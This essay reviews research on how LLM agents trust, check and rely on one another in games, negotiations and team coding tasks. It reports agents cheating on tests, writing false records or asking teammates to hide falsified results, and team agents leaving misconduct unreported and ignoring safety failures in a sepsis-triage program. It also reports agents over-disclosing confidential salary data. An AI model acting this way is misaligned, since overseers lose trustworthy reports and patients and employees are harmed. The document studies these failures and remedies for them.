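Chen (2026), in *Trust Between AI Agents*, put teams of four agents in a survival game. To escape, a team needs a password with four parts, and each agent can work out one part by solving an arithmetic puzzle. Each agent can also see which agents have endorsed an answer to each of the other puzzles, but not the answers. Every agent starts with four coins. In each round it can pass, pay a coin to see another agent's puzzle and solve it, or volunteer a complete password. A correct password frees all the surviving agents, and each agent's score is the number of coins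 it has left. A wrong password kills the agent that volunteered it. If nobody volunteers, the game eliminates an agent at random.

The agents therefore had something to lose, though only within the game. An agent that relies on a teammate's wrong answer can die and score nothing, but one that checks everything spends its coins and risks elimination while it waits.

Three of the agents ran on the model under test. The fourth, D, was a script, and Chen chose the games in which it would answer incorrectly. Some models check more than others regardless of their partners, so Chen compared each model with a version without memory of earlier games. If the version with memory checked less, Chen counted the difference as trust, much as Han and colleagues define trust as reduced monitoring.

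The table gives the average number of checks per game. The last column leaves out the first game, in which D was wrong.

| Model | No memory | Memory, D always right | Memory, D wrong in the first game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.9 | 1.3 | 2.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.3 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.6 | 0.6 | 2.8 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 1.9 | 1.2 | 2.3 |
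| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.2 | 5.7 | 5.2 |

When D was always right, the first four models checked 58 to 85 per cent less than they did without memory. GPT-5.4 mini checked about 40 per cent less, but the paper contradicts itself on whether that drop is statistically significant. Gemini 2.5 Flash's rate of checking hardly changed.

A single mistake by D in the first game affected how much the models checked in very different ways. Gemini 3.1 Pro checked about as much as it did without memory, even though D was right in the next ten games. Opus and GPT-5.1 checked less than they did without memory, but more than they did when D had never failed. Sonnet checked no more than it did when D had never failed.

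Chen also had D answer correctly for three games and then fail in the next two. In the games where D was right, Opus averaged 2.5 checks and Sonnet 2.9, compared with 2.2 and 2.1 when D failed in the first two games instead. Both models therefore checked the team more when D failed after a good record, but they aimed a smaller share of those checks at D. The share was 27 per cent for Opus, about half of what it was after failures at the start, and 39 per cent for Sonnet, about two-thirds. Chen suggests that the three good games partly protected D with Opus. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro aimed a larger share of their checks at D when it failed after a good record. In the last three games, their shares were 92 and 43 per cent, compared with 82 and 21 per cent when D failed at the start. Each pattern had only ten runs, so these comparisons are uncertain.

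The counts in the table cover checks on the whole team. Without memory, GPT-5.1 made only about 7 per cent of its checks on D, or one check every five games. Most of the checks it later stopped making were on the other agents, which were copies of itself and had also been reliable. The drop in checks is therefore better evidence that GPT-5.1 came to trust its team than that it came to trust D.

After a single early failure, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro singled D out. The share of checks aimed at D rose from 7 to 48 per cent for GPT-5.1 and from 3 to 28 per cent for Gemini. Opus and Sonnet kept aiming about a quarter of their checks at D, as they had without memory. Singling D out saves coins if D is the problem, but the game never announced that D was wrong. The agents had to infer it from conflicting endorsements or from the death of a teammate that had volunteered a password, so some caution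 about the whole team was reasonable.

### How long a bad record lasts

Checking declined again as D kept giving correct answers, but after eleven games most models still checked more than they did with a D that had never failed.

The timing of the failures mattered too. When D failed in the first and second games, Sonnet aimed 57 per cent of its checks at D over the rest of the run. When D failed in the first and fifth games, the figure was 24 per cent. For Opus, the figures were 53 and 37 per cent. Counting successes and failures can't explain such a difference, since an agent using the TRAVOS formula would have put D's reliability at 0.58 on average in the first case and 0.61 in the second. Chen suggests that the agents carried a brief account of D from game to game, and that two failures in a row fit the account "D is unreliable" better than two failures further apart.

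Consecutive failures changed whom Opus and Sonnet checked, but the total number of checks was almost the same in both cases, at about 2.2 per game for Opus and 2.1 for Sonnet.

GPT-5.1 earned the most coins under every pattern of failures, from 3.8 per agent when D was always right to 2.6 when D failed three times. Gemini 2.5 Flash earned the least, between 0.7 and 1.2. In the games with failures, 99 per cent of its deaths happened because nobody volunteered. Chen concludes that forcing agents to check as much as possible is not a safe policy.

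That is true in this game, where D failed in at most three games out of eleven and waiting could be fatal. If D had failed half the time and waiting had cost nothing, frequent checks would have looked much better. The puzzles were simple sums, and D never reacted to being trusted or checked, though a real supplier might.

### Responding to evidence by the right amount

Chen's results show that some models adjust to a partner's record, but not whether they adjust by the right amount. Chu and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, built 324 scenarios in which a program can calculate the best decision exactly. Each scenario gives the partners' success rates and the costs of each action and of a failure. The model makes three decisions in a row, choosing actions such as delegating a job, testing a partner, helping it or taking over. The best action is the one with the lowest expected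 cost over the remaining decisions.

The models could therefore lose something, but the loss had no real consequences. Their partners were random processes, not other language models, and the models received no running score.

| Model | Best decisions | Scenarios with all three decisions best | Chose to learn when it paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.0% | 96.9% | 15 of 15 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 93.2% | 81.5% | 12 of 15 |
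| GPT-6 Luna | 91.0% | 74.7% | 12 of 15 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 90.1% | 77.8% | 9 of 15 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 85.0% | 62.3% | 1 of 15 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 81.0% | 56.5% | 3 of 15 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80.9% | 58.3% | 0 of 15 |

GPT-5.6 Sol's choices were close to perfect. The other models often reacted to evidence in the right direction but still chose badly. In one scenario, the best choice was to keep a basic contract after the partner succeeded and switch to a performance contract after it failed. Gemini and Sonnet chose the performance contract after a success and a more expensive guaranteed contract after a failure. They were right to be more cautious after a failure, but they paid for too much protection in both cases.

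Models also bought tests they didn't need. In 32 scenarios, the best first decision was not to test either partner, but Gemini bought a test in 26 of them and Sonnet in 29. In one of these scenarios, a test cost 0.30 but reduced the expected loss from later decisions by only 0.046. Across all the models, 61 of the 108 needless tests could not have improved any later decision, whatever the result.

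Some models also skipped useful tests. Haiku skipped them in 8 of the 42 scenarios where testing was worthwhile. Telling every model to test less would therefore reduce unnecessary testing but also lead to more useful tests being skipped.

The last column of the table covers learning from ordinary work. In one scenario, the model can follow one adviser's route or reserve the routes of two advisers. Reserving both has a slightly lower cost at first (1.837 instead of 1.860), but the model learns only that at least one route worked, not which one. Following a single adviser shows whether that adviser was right, which helps with later choices. Over all three decisions, the expected cost is 8.68 with one adviser and 9.28 with two.

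Sonnet took the immediate saving in 14 of the 15 scenarios of this kind. Yet in seven matched scenarios that offered the information as a separate audit, it bought the audit every time. It was evidently willing to pay for information, but didn't divide up the work in a way that would provide it. An agent with this habit might order every file from two suppliers and never learn which supplier to keep.

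Chu and Huang also gave the models the exact probabilities they needed. In a set of 24 scenarios, GPT-6 Luna then corrected four of its six mistakes but made three new ones, and Haiku corrected six of eight but made five new ones. Coleman's rule determines what to do once the probability is known, but these models sometimes chose the wrong action even when they had been given the probability.

Real buyers have a harder task because they aren't given a correct list of suppliers' failure rates. Good results here show that a model can work out the consequences of stated odds, but not that it can estimate those odds from a supplier's messages.

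### Knowing whom to trust and not using it

Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, let agents form their own opinions of each other over a series of negotiations. In each game, five agents have to settle five issues about a project, such as its budget and location. Each issue has four options, so there are 1,024 possible deals. Each agent has its own private score for every option, and receives a fallback score if the talks fail.

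One of the five agents, the saboteur, secretly aimed to make the talks fail. A deal needed only four votes, so the other four agents could pass one without the saboteur, and every game had at least seven deals that met all four agents' minimum requirements. The same agents played 20 games with different projects. After each game, every agent privately scored its trust in each of the others from 0 to 1. It carried these scores into the next game, but not the record of what had happened.

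An agent that turned down a deal worth 77 points might end up with a fallback of 67 if the talks then failed. But no agent could break a deal once it had passed, so the agents were vulnerable before an agreement, when others could block it. In the original purchase, X is vulnerable after the agreement because Y may not deliver.

The researchers focused on Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast, with reasoning switched on. They produced the scores in three ways: a formula based on the model's counts of good and bad behaviour, a fixed set of five measures, and the model's own criteria. By the fifth game, honest agents gave the saboteur their lowest score in at least 82.5 per cent of assessments in the main setting. But simply showing the agents these scores did not significantly increase the share of games that ended in a deal.

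Sarker and colleagues then added advice on how to interpret the scores and use them when proposing and voting. To test its effect alone, they gave the agents the same scores that earlier agents had formed without the advice. These are the shares of games in which Grok agents reached a deal when one of them had instructions to bargain hard.

| How agents produced the scores | Scores only | The same scores with advice |
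|---|---|---|
| Formula | 35.5% | 66.0% |
| Five fixed measures | 37.0% | 65.0% |
| Model's own criteria | 45.0% | 61.5% |

The advice raised the agreement rate by 25 points on average, although the agents' opinions of each other at the start of each game were the same. The researchers call the unused benefit the trust-agreement gap, defined as the difference between the highest agreement rate a model could reach with its scores, under any instructions for using them, and the rate it actually reaches. Nobody can try every possible instruction, so the experiment gives only a lower bound on the gap.

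The scores themselves contributed less than the 25-point difference suggests. Grok agents with no scores reached a deal in 45.5 per cent of games, so showing them scores without advice seems to have lowered the rate under two of the three methods. With advice, the rate was 55.5 per cent for random scores and about 64 per cent for real ones. When every score was fixed at 0.5, it was 49 per cent. The real scores helped, but some of the improvement may have come from the advice alone.

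The effect also depended on the setting and the model. When two agents had instructions to bargain hard, the advice raised Grok's agreement rate by only 3.5 to 8 points, which could be chance. Gemini's best scores were more accurate than Grok's, but the advice did not significantly change its agreement rate in that setting.

### From opinion to action

Castelfranchi and Falcone's distinction between trust as an attitude, a decision and an act fits these results well. The scores represent the attitude and the votes the acts. In many failed games, an honest agent joined the saboteur in rejecting a deal that all the honest agents could have accepted. With Gemini in the main setting, this happened in about 90 per cent of the games that failed despite trust scores. The agent that cast the deciding vote had usually identified the saboteur, but it noted in only 0.8 per cent of cases that its vote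 would decide the result.

One agent recorded high trust in the proposer, then rejected a deal worth 77 in the hope of one worth 92. It may still have understood trust, since an agent can think well of a proposer and refuse its deal because a better offer may come along. Some of the agents were also partly following instructions to hold out for more. The problem is that they kept holding out even when the saboteur was certain to vote no and one more refusal would make the deal fail.

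X's owner could avoid some of this by using the language model only to collect evidence about Y. A fixed formula would turn the evidence into an estimate, and ordinary code would compare the estimate with 0.6. Sarker and colleagues tested the first two steps. When the model only reported good and bad behaviour and a formula calculated the scores, agents identified the saboteur in at least 89 per cent of assessments with both Gemini and Grok. The other two methods each worked well with one model and less well with the other.

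Language models may be more useful for explaining why one party trusts another. In *Can LLMs Reason About Trust?*, Debnath, Cranefield and colleagues (2025) tested this with a pilot study that drew on Castelfranchi and Falcone's theory. They asked models to judge willingness, competence and safety (confidence that the other person will do no harm). The models judged trust between two fictional people, so nothing was at stake for the models.

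Four models (GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B, Mixtral 8x7B and Gemma 2 9B) read five conversations between a professor and Alex, who hopes to do a doctorate. Alex starts well, then misses two deadlines and finally leaves for a job in industry. After each conversation, the models had to describe what each person wanted, how much they trusted each other and how they could build more trust. Answers about two of the conversations were scored from 0 to 3 by how closely they matched the first author's own.

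After the missed deadlines, three of the models scored 3 for the overall level of trust, while Mixtral scored 1. Llama was one of the three, but it scored only 1 on both willingness and competence, so it reached the expected verdict for largely different reasons. Castelfranchi and Falcone would consider this a serious weakness, because the right remedy depends on the reasons. An easier task may help if Alex lacks skill, but it probably won't if Alex has lost interest. GPT-4o did best overall, though it credited the professor with advice the professor never gave.

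This is weak evidence about how well models understand trust, because the standard was the opinion of a single person who was also one of the researchers. In a second part of the study, the models played a supervisor or a student and planned how to win the other's trust, for example by replying warmly and sharing their publications. Nobody played the other person, so we can't tell whether the plans would work. A dishonest supplier could also follow such a plan, so a model that is good at winning trust doesn't necessarily deserve it.

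### Telling a trusted partner too much

So far the main problems have been too much checking and too little cooperation. *The Trust Paradox in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2025) examines a harm of trusting too much. In its experiments, one agent holds confidential information and another asks it for help with a task. For example, a project manager may need to know the total cost of a team's salaries. The first agent should give the total, but it might also reveal each person's name and pay.

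The researchers set the trust level at 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9 and ran 1,488 exchanges across 19 scenarios. They counted how often the first agent revealed more than the task required. The table gives the results for four models running on the same agent software.

| Model | Low trust | Medium trust | High trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 12% | 42% | 50% |
| Qwen | 13% | 37% | 56% |
| GPT | 5% | 34% | 41% |
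| Llama-3-8B | 5% | 22% | 71% |

All four models disclosed more as the trust level rose. The researchers set that level in the instructions, for instance by telling an agent that it trusted an employee very much, so the agents did not form this trust themselves. The researchers also tied the trust level to how strictly the agent refused requests and how much detail it gave, which probably explains part of the increase. The agents had nothing to lose by disclosing too much, unlike a real company.

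Xu and colleagues call this a paradox because they also report that higher trust helped agents complete their tasks, but the evidence for that benefit is unclear. The success rates they quote for Llama-3-8B at low and high trust, 0.05 and 0.71, are the same as its disclosure rates, and the chart they cite for task success shows disclosure. The experiment gives much stronger evidence for the danger of high trust than for its benefits.

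X might make the same mistake if it trusted Y enough to pay in advance and therefore sent Y a whole customer database, when Y needs only the column of dates. Castelfranchi and Falcone tie trust to a task, which would help here, because trusting Y to clean dates is no reason to trust it with customers' addresses. An agent told only that it "trusts Jay very much" has to guess what to trust Jay to do.

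Xu and colleagues tried two remedies. Dividing the confidential information among several agents reduced Llama's disclosure rate at high trust from 71 to 38 per cent, and adding an agent to oversee disclosures reduced it to 36 per cent. But dividing the information raised the rate at low trust from 5 to 15 per cent. The researchers attribute this to the extra messages the agents had to exchange, which their strict measure counted as slight disclosures.

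### Permissions that can be withdrawn

Another option is to base an agent's permissions on trust and keep reviewing them. In *Trust-Gated Capability Control*, Nipu, Mitra and colleagues (2026) propose a system that gives agents short-lived permissions, for example to use a tool or change a file. The system scores each agent on five aspects of trust, including whether it gives reliable information, cooperates and keeps to its role. A low score on one aspect also lowers the scores on aspects that depend on it. An agent keeps a permission only while its combined score stays high enough, as well as its score on any aspect that the permission specifically requires.

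The proposed combined score stays close to the weakest aspect, which is meant to stop an agent from keeping its access just by being polite. If Y is polite and cooperative but its answers have become unreliable, an average could hide the problem, but under the combined score Y would lose the permission.

Failures can count more heavily than successes. If they count three times as much, an agent that is right a share r of the time ends up, in the long run, with a score of about

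r / (r + 3(1 − r)).

An agent that is right nine times in ten therefore scores only 0.75. Such scoring may be sensible for dangerous permissions, but the result, like the weighted scores in Güven, should not be used in Coleman's rule. Y would have to succeed about 92 per cent of the time to score 0.8. X would then refuse to give the urgent job to a supplier that succeeds 85 per cent of the time, although hiring it would bring X an average of 30 instead of 20.

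Nipu and colleagues prove that the system withdraws high-risk permissions when an agent's reliability falls far enough, however well the agent behaves otherwise. In their simulation, an agent's reliability dropped from about 90 to 30 per cent while it remained cooperative, and the system withdrew its permission after three steps on average. The simulation used no language models, and its agents had nothing to lose. It generated the evidence at random from reliabilities the researchers had chosen.

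The proof assumes that a test can detect when an agent's information has become unreliable. Finding such a test is likely to be the hardest part in practice, especially if X hires Y because X can't judge the work. Withdrawing a permission also can't undo earlier harm. Three steps may be quick enough to protect a file with a backup, but too slow to protect a customer list that Y can copy in one step.

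### Who checks the finished work?

Even a capable agent may fail to check its teammates' work. In *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence*, Wu, Pappu and colleagues (2026) tested 19 models on 240 teamwork tasks. In some tasks, the model takes over from a weaker one that has cheated on a test or written a false record. A good teammate should check the work, fix it and tell the team what happened. The models had no payoff of their own, so these tasks measure how carefully they work rather than how much they would risk by relying on a partner.

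Gemini 4 Argon passed 98 per cent of these tests, GPT-6 Astra 84 per cent, Claude Fable 5.1 70 per cent and Claude Opus 5.5 64 per cent. The open model gpt-oss-120b passed only 7 per cent. Wu and colleagues counted only tasks a model could solve alone, so a simple lack of skill is unlikely to explain the failures.

The first four models passed all the tests in which a teammate falsified or hid a result and asked them to go along with it. They seem better at reporting misconduct they are shown than at dealing with bad work they have to find. The comparison isn't exact, because a model that takes over bad work also has to repair it. Wu and colleagues found that this good behaviour could break down in larger teams, where group pressure led to more unsafe approvals and misconduct went unreported because agents had not inspected everything.

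*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams running on the same model. In one task, both had to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient costs 4,000 dollars, discharging one costs 500, and a missed case is fatal. Both were told that the program should catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost per patient to 1,000 dollars or less.

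Nobody could meet both the detection target and the budget. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis. Catching 27 of them would cost at least 1,445 dollars per patient, while staying within the budget would mean treating at most 14 people and missing at least half the cases. The researchers wanted to see which target the agents would give up. The agents had nothing to lose, since any harm would fall on the patients.

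Each team had a manager and eight programmers, who each wrote one part of the program. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agents' programs. The gap was 36 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. More capable models did not always do worse in teams, since Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five on another task.

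Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the difference to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to test whether the whole system was safe. When they noticed a problem, they were more likely to ignore it, explain it away or treat it as another agent's job. Often they were simply keeping to their assigned part.

Agents can therefore check less without trusting more, just as X could when its owner cut the inspection budget. A programmer in one of these teams might skip a test because it trusts its teammates, or because testing the whole program is not its task. The researchers did not measure trust, but the second explanation fits their results better.

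A group chat didn't reliably solve the problem, and neither did more reviewing, even when reviewers were told to look for safety failures. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write down the safety requirements for the whole system and to make one programmer responsible for meeting them, with authority to change any part of the program. If X's owner divided the dataset among eight agents, the equivalent would be to write down what counts as clean data and put one agent in charge of testing the complete file, with permission to correct any section.
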